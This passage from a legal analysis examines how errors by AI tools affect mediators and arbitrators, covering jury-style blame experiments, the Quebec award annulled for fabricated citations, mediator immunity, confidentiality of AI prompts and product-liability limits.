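The hospital's responsibility depends on where the mediator called the demand fixed. If it was in a joint session and the hospital's team stayed silent, they knew the truth and chose not to correct the mediator. If it was in a private meeting with the contractor, the hospital's team had no chance to correct the mediator.

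Consent is a better defence in commercial cases than in most others, because two companies with solicitors can usually refuse a deal and go to court. A commander whose town is running out of food has fewer alternatives, so agreeing to a ceasefire based on a wrong analysis shifts less responsibility onto the commander. Peace agreements and family settlements also bind people who never consented to them, such as villagers near a new front line or a child who changes schools.

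### How people assign blame in experiments

Elish notes that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A contractor that signed a bad deal may well blame itself, and there is some evidence that other people would blame it too.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. In one, a cloned voice convinced a man that his wife had been kidnapped. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% of them put some of it on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again. Where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to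 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the movement.

The kidnapping victim resembles the contractor because both could have checked a false claim and did not. The mediator is in the user's position. A complaint about a mediation must also name a person or an organisation, so the mediator or the party that signed may receive some of the blame that people would like to put on the software.

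People may blame a machine heavily when they are free to do so. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a bad outcome involving a person and an AI system. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. This seems to contradict Elish, but blaming the AI had no consequences for the participants, and nobody had to pay compensation. The sample was also small, and participants read only one story. An experiment on shared driving by Awad and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, fits Elish better because people blamed the automated driver less when the human driver had also made a mistake.

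Other studies compare people who follow AI advice with people who override it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers collected in 2023 and 2024 from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

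When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated doctors who followed the advice higher than doctors who rejected it. The ratings were 5.45 versus 4.74 among the Americans, 6.03 versus 5.31 among the German physicians, and 5.24 versus 4.73 among the German public. These gaps are small to medium, about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors were rated about the same whether they followed or rejected the advice. Agreeing with the AI seems to protect a doctor mainly when the advice matches normal practice.

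The medical comparison applies only partly to mediation. Medicine has standard doses, but mediation has no standard answer to what a hospital will settle for. The closest equivalent is a normal habit of care, such as checking the brief before calling a demand fixed. A mediator who followed the AI without doing this would be like the doctor who gave an unusual dose on its advice, and could expect less protection. The doctor also chose the treatment, whereas a mediator advises people who choose for themselves. An earlier study of AI advice in bail decisions, by Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021), has the same limitation, because a judge imposes the result.

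Whether advice comes from a human or an AI seems to make little difference to how others judge the person who follows it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI one when the decision-maker had followed the advice. The gap was 2.6 points for generous advice and 2.0 for selfish advice, a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Participants did not punish decision-makers less for following a human than for following an AI. A mediator who acts on mistaken advice is therefore likely to receive about the same blame whether it came from an assistant or a model.

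Developers also bear some of the blame. The clinicians in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) divided liability between five parties after an AI agent had issued a prescription without asking a doctor to review it. On average, they assigned the developer 0.29 points more responsibility when the AI had been highly confident than when it had been unsure. The tool in the hospital case has a similar fault, since it summarised a damaged page as if it were clean.

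*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, recommends that clinicians write down a reason for accepting or rejecting AI advice, other than the fact that a system produced it. A mediator could do the same in one line, such as "fixed demand, confirmed with the hospital's solicitor at 10:40". Writing that line would also have given the mediator a chance to discover the certificate.

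None of these experiments included a victim who had negotiated and signed the agreement that harmed them, so they cannot show how much a signature adds to the blame. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants the hospital case as a signed settlement and the other half a version in which an arbitrator read the same faulty summary and imposed the same terms.

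## The Quebec arbitration award annulled for its use of AI

An arbitrator's written reasons can expose careless use of AI. On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* because none of the legal authorities behind the arbitrator's reasoning was genuine. The law firm Mayer Brown's commentary *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes this as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

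### The claim and the award

Centre de Santé Osman provides accommodation for adults on behalf of a public health authority in Montreal, now part of Santé Québec. It complained that it had places available from August 2019 but received no payment until its first resident arrived, and it claimed about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars. The authority refused the claim in August 2021 and said that November that its position was final.

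A national agreement governing such disputes gives a provider 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. Only the authority and ARIHQ, the association that represents the providers, can extend this deadline. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal. The authority replied that the claim was far too late.

The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten names, and the case went to Michel Jeanniot. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim on 8 August 2025 because of the missed deadline, so he never considered whether the authority owed Osman the money.

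The legal question was whether the 90-day clause was valid. Quebec's Civil Code allows three years to bring a claim for breach of contract and forbids contracts from changing such limitation periods. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the clause cut this period to 90 days. Jeanniot answered that it was a forfeiture clause, under which a party loses a contractual right by acting too late, and that it did not change the limitation period. He cited five authorities for this.

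| What the arbitrator cited | What it was supposed to show | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| A 2016 article by Frédéric Bachand | Forfeiture rests on freedom of contract | Nobody could find the article |
| A 2005 Court of Appeal decision on a Montreal union | Clear and reasonable forfeiture clauses are valid | The reference number belongs to another decision |
| A 2011 Superior Court decision on Yellow Pages | Forfeiture by contract is lawful | The reference number belongs to another decision |
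| A 2002 Court of Appeal decision on a school board | A forfeiture clause is not a limitation period | The reference number belongs to another decision |
| A 2018 arbitration award on a Montreal hospital | An arbitrator had accepted a 30-day limit in a contract | No such award exists. A similar number leads to a real case about a 30-day limit in the Labour Code |

Finding the problem took no technical skill, because anyone can look up a Canadian decision in a legal database by its reference, which consists of the year, a code for the court and a number. Osman gave the court the unrelated decisions that the cited references led to, and Quebec's legal information service, SOQUIJ, confirmed that the 2018 award did not exist. The other cases in the award appeared only where Jeanniot summarised the parties' arguments. On 5 and 6 November 2025, just inside the three-month time limit, Osman and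 ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award.

### From false citations to a delegated decision

Their first argument was that the award broke the rule on limitation periods. Sheehan rejected it because a Quebec court cannot review whether an arbitrator got the law right, even if the award is surprising or legally weak. He also pointed to a real 2012 Court of Appeal decision that upheld a clause giving a construction contractor 120 days to notify a claim. Jeanniot could have cited that decision to support roughly the same result.

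The second argument was that Jeanniot had not followed the arbitration procedure, because he had delegated part of the decision to AI. The law allows a court to annul an award for a serious breach of the procedure the parties agreed on. It does not mention AI, so Sheehan had to explain why delegation would be such a breach. He gave several reasons:

- Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person.
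- Writing reasons is part of deciding. Judges often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.
- Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects their own opinion and nobody else's.
- The public would lose confidence in arbitration if someone or something else made the decision.

He connected this to an old legal maxim, "he who decides must hear". A party has a real hearing only if the person who listens to the arguments also decides the case. Osman and ARIHQ had separately complained that Jeanniot denied them a hearing, but they withdrew that complaint in court. So the maxim supports the rule against delegation in this judgment and is not a separate ground for annulling the award.

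The rule against delegation allows arbitrators to use research assistants, clerks, translators and notes from the parties' lawyers, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. Sheehan also saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, and he listed summarising documents, transcribing recordings and legal research among the common uses. Delegation begins when the arbitrator stops controlling the reasoning and checking the result.

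Santé Québec objected that nobody had called an expert to prove that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, and that anyone could see where the reference numbers led. Santé Québec also relied on cases in which the Federal Court had accepted the use of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows immigration officers an applicant's file. Those cases did not help, because the evidence in them showed that an officer had made each decision, and Chinook does not use AI to decide anything.

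The weakest part of the judgment is its inference from false citations to delegation. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot later told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he decided the case himself and the software supplied only the authorities, so his conduct might be better described as carelessness than as delegation.

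Even on his account, the arbitrator looked for authorities only after reaching his conclusion, so he gave up the chance to learn from them that it was wrong. He used the tool to support his reasoning, so it was unlikely to return cases against it. All five references concerned forfeiture, but Sheehan thought the 90-day clause was not a forfeiture clause, because under Quebec law only legislation can create forfeiture of that kind. Reading real cases might have corrected the arbitrator's mistake.

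Some of Sheehan's general statements about AI are questionable, though the annulment does not depend on them. He described computer programs as following a fixed logic towards a predetermined result, but in the next paragraph described AI as reproducing whatever is statistically most likely. He also wrote that information typed into an AI tool enters its database and may reach other users, which is a risk with some services but not all.

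### A new arbitrator, and the question of harm

Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. He did not decide whether the claim was too late, and the new arbitrator may well dismiss it again. He also awarded costs, which the losing side normally pays, so Santé Québec probably has to pay for the arbitrator's mistake.

The judge limited the ruling. An award with a few wrong references, or one where AI played a small part or dealt with a minor issue, might stand. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Here the false authorities were the only ones supporting the reasoning, so a party could reasonably think that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

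That is a fairly generous test of harm, given that a real decision pointed the same way. But the court heard that another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue, so the result was not certain. An English court would ask whether the irregularity caused "substantial injustice". Mayer Brown thinks a challenge there could fail if the outcome would have been the same without the false citations.

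Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec provision closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards. Judges elsewhere could therefore adopt the Quebec court's reasoning, though none appears to have done so yet. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a commentary on the judgment, mentions no appeal.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American case shows how hard it is to prove that an arbitrator used AI when the award contains no invented sources. LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam game store. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, published by the Silicon Valley arbitration and mediation centre SVAMC, reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas and New Year holidays. In April 2025 LaPaglia asked a federal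 court in California to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI.

The evidence was circumstantial. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for private writing and had wanted to finish before a trip. According to Globes' *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?*, the arbitrator flew to the Galápagos Islands on the day the award went out. LaPaglia also complained that the award discussed matters nobody had raised, such as the game platform Roblox and a cloud partnership between Sony and Microsoft.

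A clerk in the office of LaPaglia's lawyer pasted one paragraph into ChatGPT and asked whether AI could have written it. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI*, the chatbot listed awkward phrasing, redundancy and overgeneralisation as signs of AI, but tired lawyers can write that way too. A more useful test would have asked ChatGPT the same question about paragraphs the arbitrator wrote before chatbots existed, to see whether its answer differed.

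Valve replied that the clerk's query was the only evidence of AI use, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. This reply understates the point about Roblox, but an arbitrator who knows the games industry could have added such facts from memory. Adding them might itself be a fault, since the parties had no chance to respond, but it is weak evidence that AI wrote the award.

The judge dismissed the case on 9 December 2025 on what Simson (2025), in *Judge Won't Nix Alleged AI-Tainted Award In Gaming Fight*, calls technical grounds. These concerned the court's jurisdiction, so the judge did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would matter.

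American law already had a rule against delegation. In an 1853 Virginia case, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, arbitrators appointed other people to examine the accounts and vouchers, then adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers themselves. The court set the award aside, and the rule applied whether or not the conclusions were right. A mediator who relies on a summary and never opens the brief does much the same as those arbitrators.

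### An error that invents nothing

The false citations in the Quebec award showed that something was wrong with it. They were also good evidence that AI was the cause, because people rarely make up five authorities complete with reference numbers. Most AI errors provide neither kind of evidence. Jeffrey Hamera, an arbitration lawyer quoted in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Simson, 2026), calls the Quebec case "kind of an anomaly" because the arbitrator did not follow current practice on checking citations.

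In the Quebec case, the authority's letter rejecting the claim mentions an email of 8 April, which the authority insists did not reopen the negotiations. In a hypothetical version of the case with a subtler error, a language model summarises the file for the arbitrator and leaves out this email. The arbitrator then cites only real cases but dismisses the claim because nothing has happened since 2021.

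Osman would know about the email and would see from the award that the arbitrator had not considered it, but it could do very little. Overlooking a document looks like an ordinary human mistake, and a Quebec court cannot annul an award because the arbitrator misjudged the facts. Osman could argue that the arbitrator had not really heard its case, but it would have to show more than the absence of one email from the reasons.

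| Fault in the award | Can the loser find it? | Does it point to AI? | Could a Quebec court annul the award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the authorities are invented | Yes, by looking them up | Strongly | Yes |
| One is invented among ten real ones | Yes, by looking them up | Strongly, but only for that citation | Perhaps not |
| A real case does not support the point | Yes, by reading the case | Weakly | Not for the error alone |
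| The arbitrator ignored a document | Yes, if the loser remembers it | Hardly at all | Rarely |
| The AI chose the outcome and argued it well | No | No | In principle, but nobody would know to ask |

The last row poses a problem for the court's reasoning. The rule against delegation protects the parties' right to a decision by the person they chose, so it should apply however good the software is. An arbitrator who lets an excellent model decide the whole case breaks the rule more completely than one who asks a poor tool for footnotes, but only the second is likely to be caught. As the tools improve, written reasons will contain less evidence of delegation, though the losing party will still be able to check them for mistakes in the argument.

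In *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co*, the German law firm Gleiss Lutz expects the harder cases to involve summaries of the facts, legal research and suggested wording, any of which can influence an arbitrator through automation bias. A record of how the arbitrator used AI would help in such cases, and Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep one. But a losing party may never be able to see it, because the duty to keep deliberations secret, which Sheehan used as an argument against delegation, may also protect an arbitrator's notes and prompts.

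### What carries over to a mediator

The rule against delegating a decision does not apply directly to mediators, because they have no decision to delegate. If a mediator let a chatbot run the entire session, the parties would still be free to refuse the terms. The remedy does not carry over either. Osman and ARIHQ asked a judge to annul an award that an arbitrator had imposed on them, whereas the contractor in the hospital case would have to challenge an agreement it had signed or bring a claim against the mediator, which is difficult for other reasons.

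The first of Sheehan's reasons does apply to mediators. People often choose a particular mediator for that person's experience and judgement, and they listen to a discouraging remark about their case because of who is making it, so they have some right to expect that the remark is the mediator's own. This expectation is weaker when a court or a mediation scheme assigns the mediator.

The maxim about hearing also applies to mediation, but there the parties decide, so they are the ones who need to hear. When a mediator walks between two rooms, each side hears the other only through the mediator. The contractor decided to give up £200,000 without ever hearing what the hospital had written on page 41. If the mediator reads only an AI summary of the brief, the party making the decision is two steps removed from what the other side wrote.

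Sheehan thought that decision-makers face greater dangers from AI than lawyers do, because the authority of a decision depends on the decision-maker's own reasons. Mediators don't issue decisions, but they may need to take more care than lawyers or decision-makers because their mistakes are harder to catch. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing lawyer and the judge can both look it up. When an arbitrator does, the losing side has the written award and, in Quebec, three months to challenge it. A mediator who repeats an invented case in a private meeting may be speaking to one worried client who has an hour to decide and may leave with no written record of it.

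The risk is greatest when a mediator shows a party an AI-written arbitrator's opinion that goes against that party. Such an opinion could contain the same kind of citation as Jeanniot's award, in the same confident legal style. The mediator should check every authority first and leave a copy of the opinion with the party's lawyer so that someone else can check them too.

### The mediator's proposal

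The closest thing to an award in mediation is the mediator's proposal, which is usually a settlement figure. Some mediators already use AI to prepare these proposals. Each side normally answers in private, and the mediator announces a deal only if both accept. The parties can refuse, but a figure from a neutral person who has heard both sides carries more weight than either side's own offers.

A mediator's proposal usually comes without reasons, which can make an error worse. For example, a customer sues a software supplier for £1,000,000 under a contract that limits the supplier's liability to £400,000. The mediator asks a language model what the claim is worth. The model estimates a 60% chance that the customer will win but does not account for the limit, so it values the claim at 60% of £1,000,000, or £600,000. With the limit, the same method gives 60% of £400,000, or £240,000.

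The supplier's lawyer knows about the limit and will be surprised by £600,000, but cannot tell that the mediator overlooked it. The lawyer is more likely to assume that the mediator considered the clause and thinks a court would refuse to enforce it. The lawyer may then advise the supplier to accept, because an experienced neutral seems to have found a weakness in the defence. If an arbitrator had ignored the clause in a written award, the lawyer would have noticed the omission.

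One line with the proposal would expose the mistake: "£600,000, from a 60% chance of recovering £1,000,000, estimated with AI from both briefs." The lawyer would ask about the limit before the client answered. A mediator can do better than an arbitrator here because the parties see the reasoning while they can still say no. An arbitrator gives reasons after the decision, when correcting a mistake may take months of litigation.

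Mediators have good reason to be reluctant to explain their figures. A proposal often reflects what each side might accept as well as what the claim is worth, and much of that information comes from private meetings. A mediator cannot write that the figure is £450,000 because the supplier admitted it could go that high. Giving reasons about the merits may also offend the side they go against, and the mediator may lose that side's trust just when both sides need to agree.

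These objections apply to the part of the figure based on what the parties told the mediator in confidence. The estimate of the claim's value, which is the part AI is most likely to supply, can usually be explained from documents that both sides have. A mediator could first give the parties that estimate and its assumptions, let both lawyers correct it, and then make the proposal without explaining the final adjustment.

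The parties could also agree to let software produce the figure. Arbitration Matters notes that the American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes decided only on documents, and that parties who choose such a system will have little room to complain later about delegation. A mediator who presents the software's £600,000 as a personal judgement has no such consent, but consent would answer Sheehan's first objection in mediation too if the mediator told the parties that the figure came from the software and what material it used.

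## Immunity, confidentiality and the difficulty of suing a mediator

The contractor in the hospital case has already signed, so it can no longer refuse the deal. To recover the £200,000, it could sue the mediator, ask a court to undo the settlement, or sue the company that made the AI tool. Each claim needs evidence about what happened in the mediation, and the law often keeps that evidence out of court. The rules vary between countries. Some of the clearest rulings on mediators come from American courts, but they predate language models, so applying them to a faulty AI summary takes some guesswork.

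### Suing the mediator

In 1990 Jerome Wagshal sued the manager of a property he owned in Washington, D.C. The judge sent the case to a compulsory but non-binding settlement programme and appointed Mark Foster as case evaluator, a neutral who helps the parties judge how strong their cases are. Wagshal questioned Foster's neutrality after the first session. Foster withdrew in a letter to the judge, adding that the case "can and should be settled if the parties are willing to act reasonably". The judge appointed another evaluator, and the case settled a few months later. Wagshal then sued Foster, whose conduct, he argued, had forced Wagshal to accept far less than he could have won.

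In *Wagshal v. Foster* (1994), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Foster, a case evaluator, had the same absolute immunity from damages as a judge. The court treated mediators and case evaluators alike and applied a three-part test. First, Foster's work resembled a judge's, because identifying the issues, scheduling the exchange of evidence and coordinating settlement efforts all took discretion. Second, disappointed litigants were likely to harass people in this role. An evaluator often has to tell a party that its case is weaker than it thought, and a party that cannot sue the judge may be tempted to sue the evaluator instead. Third, the system had other safeguards, since Wagshal could have complained to the judge.

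This immunity would probably cover a court-appointed mediator who repeated a faulty AI summary. A judge keeps immunity after making a mistake, and the court asked only whether Foster's acts were of a kind that evaluators properly perform. The test depends on the general function, and telling one side what the other wants is an ordinary part of a mediator's work, though the contractor might argue that a mediator who passes on a model's sentence unread has used no discretion.

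The people around the mediator may be less protected from lawsuits. The D.C. Circuit noted that law clerks share a judge's immunity, while the US Supreme Court had refused it to court reporters, who transcribe word for word and have no discretion. The mediator's assistant, who decided what to cut from the summary, resembles a clerk, while the scanning firm that garbled the line about the certificate looks more like a court reporter.

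The third part of the test fits AI errors badly. Wagshal could complain because his lawyer received a copy of Foster's letter. A party who never sees the AI summary has nothing to take to the judge until it is too late. When Wagshal's lawyer did object that Foster seemed to have formed a view of the case, the judge still refused to ask Foster about it because the process was confidential.

The ruling covers only a court's own programme. UN envoys have a separate immunity under international law, and private mediators usually rely on their contracts, which often exclude or limit liability. Even without such a clause, a claim may not be worth bringing. The contractor might estimate that it has a 60% chance of getting the evidence before a court, a 70% chance of proving that the mediator was careless and a 60% chance of proving that it would otherwise have held out for the money. If these are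 independent, it has about a 25% chance of winning. Its average loss, allowing for the chance that the hospital would have refused anyway, was £180,000, so the claim is worth about £45,000 before legal costs.

### Undoing the settlement

Kalliope and David Valchine went to court-ordered mediation in Florida in August 1999 to end a marriage of nearly 12 years. After seven or eight hours in separate rooms, they signed a 23-page agreement, and a month later she asked the court to set it aside. She testified that the mediator told her that her husband's pensions were worth only about $200 a month, that she had no right to them and that fighting for them would cost at least $70,000. She said neither she nor the mediator knew at the time what the pensions were worth. She later calculated that she had lost about $34,000 on the other assets alone. She added that she would have gone to trial if she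 had known the legal fees might be as little as $15,000.

The wife in *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine* (2001) complained that she had given up a claim because of figures that the mediator supplied and nobody checked, much as a party might complain after a bad AI valuation. Under Florida law, pressure from a third party does not normally invalidate a contract, and there was no evidence that her husband or his lawyer knew of any misconduct. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal made an exception because a court-appointed mediator acts as an agent of the court. It held that a judge can refuse to enforce an agreement that resulted directly from the mediator's substantial violation of the professional rules. The court did not decide whether her account was true and sent the case back for findings.

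Florida's statutory immunity for mediators does not block this remedy, because it deprives the other side of the settlement and does not seek damages from the mediator. But a party misled by AI would have to show that the mediator broke a rule. The Florida rules quoted in the judgment forbid a mediator to misrepresent a material fact "intentionally or knowingly". A mediator who repeats a false summary but believes it does neither. It is less clear whether the rule covers a mediator who suspects that the tool drops conditions and repeats its output anyway.

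Another of the quoted rules bars mediators from giving a personal or professional opinion on how the court will decide the case. A mediator who told one spouse, "You have a 10% chance of getting the pensions," would break this rule if the estimate sounded like the mediator's own. If the mediator said that a model had produced the figure, a court would have to decide whether passing on the forecast counts as giving an opinion. It probably should count, because the party hears the forecast from a neutral mediator who thought it worth repeating.

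The contractor would face further obstacles. Its mediator worked for a private centre, so no court could treat the mediator as the court's own agent. The contractor's best argument would be that the hospital's team shared in the misconduct by keeping quiet when it heard the mediator call the demand fixed. Having a lawyer may also count against the contractor. In a survey of such cases in the *Harvard Negotiation Law Review*, Tetunic discusses courts that upheld settlements after looking at whether the parties had signed a binding contract and had lawyers with them.

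### What a court may hear

Michael Cassel could not use the evidence he needed to sue his lawyers over a mediated settlement. He was in a dispute over the Von Dutch clothing label and had agreed with his lawyers to take no less than $2 million. After 14 hours of mediation, he signed for $1.25 million. He sued the lawyers, alleging that they had worn him down, misrepresented the terms and threatened to abandon him just before trial. His evidence was what they had said to him in private before and during the mediation.

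In *Cassel v. Superior Court* (2011), the Supreme Court of California held that a client suing his lawyers for malpractice could not use as evidence what they had discussed in connection with a mediation. The state's Evidence Code excludes from civil cases anything people say or write during a mediation or to prepare for one, and the court refused to create an exception for claims against lawyers. Everyone involved in a communication, including the lawyers, must agree before a court can hear it. The court quoted an earlier judgment's warning that clients who mediate are in effect "relinquishing all claims for new and independent torts arising from mediation".

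The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that about a dozen American states have adopted, is more favorable to people with a grievance. The Maine Legislature's 2003 bill, *An Act To Enact the Uniform Mediation Act*, prints it with the drafters' notes. The Act gives the parties a privilege, meaning a right to keep mediation communications out of legal proceedings, and gives mediators a privilege over their own statements. One exception removes the privilege when someone needs the evidence to prove or disprove a claim of malpractice or professional misconduct against the mediator. Another applies when a party wants to cancel or rewrite the settlement, but a judge must first hold a private hearing and find that the evidence is not available elsewhere and that the need for it substantially outweighs confidentiality.

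| Evidence in the hospital case | California | Uniform Act: claim against the mediator | Uniform Act: claim to undo the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire-safety certificate, which predates the mediation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The signed settlement | Allowed if it states that it is binding | Allowed | Allowed |
| Page 41 of the hospital's brief | Excluded | Allowed | Only if the judge finds sufficient need |
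| What the mediator told the contractor | Excluded | Allowed | Only if the judge finds sufficient need, and the mediator can refuse to testify |
| The AI summary | Excluded | Probably allowed | Probably only if the judge finds sufficient need, and the mediator can refuse to hand it over |

In California, the contractor could prove that it had the certificate and gave up the money, but not why it gave the money up. Under the Uniform Act, it could prove much more in a suit against the mediator than in an attempt to undo the settlement. But if a court had appointed the mediator, immunity might defeat that suit.

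European law is narrower. Article 7 of the EU's 2008 Mediation Directive protects mediators and those who help administer a mediation from having to give evidence in civil and commercial cases. The parties can agree to lift this protection. A court can also override it for pressing reasons of public policy, such as protecting a child, or when enforcing the settlement requires disclosing its content. Article 7 has no exception for claims against the mediator or for undoing the agreement. But it does not stop the contractor from testifying about what the mediator said, though stricter national rules or the mediation contract may. It is also unclear whether a software company that stores the mediator's prompts is helping to administer the mediation.

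### Whether prompts and outputs count

A prompt that a mediator types while preparing a case fits the Uniform Act's definition of a mediation communication fairly well, because it is a written statement made for the purpose of conducting a mediation. It is less clear whether the model's answer fits. The drafters based their idea of a statement on a rule of evidence under which a statement is an assertion that an individual intends as one. No individual asserted the sentence "The hospital insists on keeping £200,000" when the model produced it.

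A judge would probably protect that answer anyway. According to the drafters' notes, a mediator's mental impressions are generally privileged if they rest even partly on mediation communications, because revealing them would reveal what the parties said. A summary of a confidential brief would also reveal what the parties said. The answer to a general question about Quebec limitation periods would reveal almost nothing if the question included no details of the case.

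In the notes' example, a tax return that a couple brings to divorce mediation is not privileged, because nobody wrote it for the mediation, but a note scribbled on it to explain a figure is. By the same reasoning, if a mediator uploads the building contract to an AI tool, a court can still see the contract but not the mediator's questions about it. California's rule is simpler because it covers any writing prepared for a mediation, including charts and compilations of information, regardless of who made the statement.

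Mediators who use a public chatbot may weaken the confidentiality of what they share with it. In February 2026 the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a criminal defendant's exchanges with a public AI platform were not privileged, according to K&L Gates' *Questions to AI Models May Be Discoverable*. The Daily Journal's *Attorney-client confidentiality melts away* (2026) reports that he noted the company's terms allowed it to collect and keep the data and train models on it, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality. The San Francisco Attorney Magazine raises the question of whether mediators who accept similar terms could also lose their protection.

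The risk looks smaller under the Uniform Act than that question implies. Heppner disclosed his own secrets, whereas the hospital's brief is also protected by the hospital's privilege, which the mediator cannot waive. The drafters also removed a provision allowing waiver by conduct, because they feared that mediators and parties would waive the privilege by accident. The opposing argument is that the drafters expected judges to borrow from the law on lawyers and clients, which Rakoff applied.

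By contrast, Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reports two June 2026 rulings in which judges in Texas and New York protected litigants' AI prompts as work product, meaning material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. A mediator isn't preparing for a lawsuit, so these rulings may help the parties more than the mediator.

### The Krafton chats

Outside mediation, a person's chatbot logs can be damaging evidence. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if sales were high enough. The studio's leaders kept operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct. In 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that a new game would trigger a payment of about $192 million. The chief executive, Changhan Kim, worried about looking like a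 "pushover".

A colleague warned Kim that dismissing the leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. At its suggestion he set up a task force, and when he asked what to do if negotiations failed, ChatGPT drafted a strategy that included locking down the studio's publishing rights. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. Krafton then dismissed three leaders and gave only one reason, that they intended to release the new game too early. After the studio's former shareholders sued, Krafton dropped that reason and instead cited the two founders' reduced roles and the leaders' downloads of company data. The judge, Lori Will, called these new reasons pretextual. She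 reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the payment. Deleting them did little to help him, because he had described the answer to one colleague on Slack and shared the later strategy with another. The law firm Sidley cites the case in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* as a warning that an executive's prompts may become evidence if they do not involve legal advice from a lawyer.

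The Krafton evidence showed what Kim asked the AI, what it answered and what he did next. The contractor would need the same kind of evidence. But Kim was running a company, and no mediation law covered his chats. If he had been preparing for a mediation in California, Krafton could have argued under *Cassel* that his prompts were writings made for that purpose and that no civil court could consider them.

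Mediators often destroy their notes soon after a case closes, and many promise the parties that they will. Routinely deleting notes under a policy agreed beforehand is very different from what Kim did, but it can remove the only evidence of where an error arose. It can also leave an innocent mediator without a defence. A mediator who checked the £200,000 demand with the hospital's solicitor at 10:40 can no longer prove it after shredding the note. Using AI makes the promise harder to keep, because the provider may hold its own copy of the prompts. A mediator who promises to destroy everything should know how long the provider keeps that copy. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) warns mediators not to assume that generative AI understands confidentiality or privilege.

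### Suing the maker of the tool

The model's provider usually has the most money, but the contractor has no contract with it. The mediator or the mediation centre has one, and standard terms for AI tools typically tell users to check the output and limit the provider's liability to a small sum. If the contractor won damages from the mediator, the mediator could probably recover very little from the provider.

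In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier, mainly by making them easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a provider's or user's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

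The EU's new Product Liability Directive did become law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. The contractor could not claim because it is not an individual and lost only money. A spouse who gave up a pension because of a bad AI valuation could not claim either, because that loss would also be purely financial.

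The directive covers medically recognised harm to psychological health. In principle, that might include a parent who became ill after agreeing to see less of a child because of a faulty analysis. The parent would still have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the illness, even though the mediator, the other parent and the parent's own decision to sign all came between the defect and the illness.

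### Secrecy or an exception

The main argument for confidentiality is that people will not speak frankly if the other side can quote them later. A hospital that tells the mediator it would accept £50,000 needs to know that this figure will not reappear at trial. The Uniform Act's commentary adds that calling mediators as tie-breaking witnesses would make them look biased. Immunity helps keep mediators available, since those who take modestly paid court cases may stop if every disappointed party can sue.

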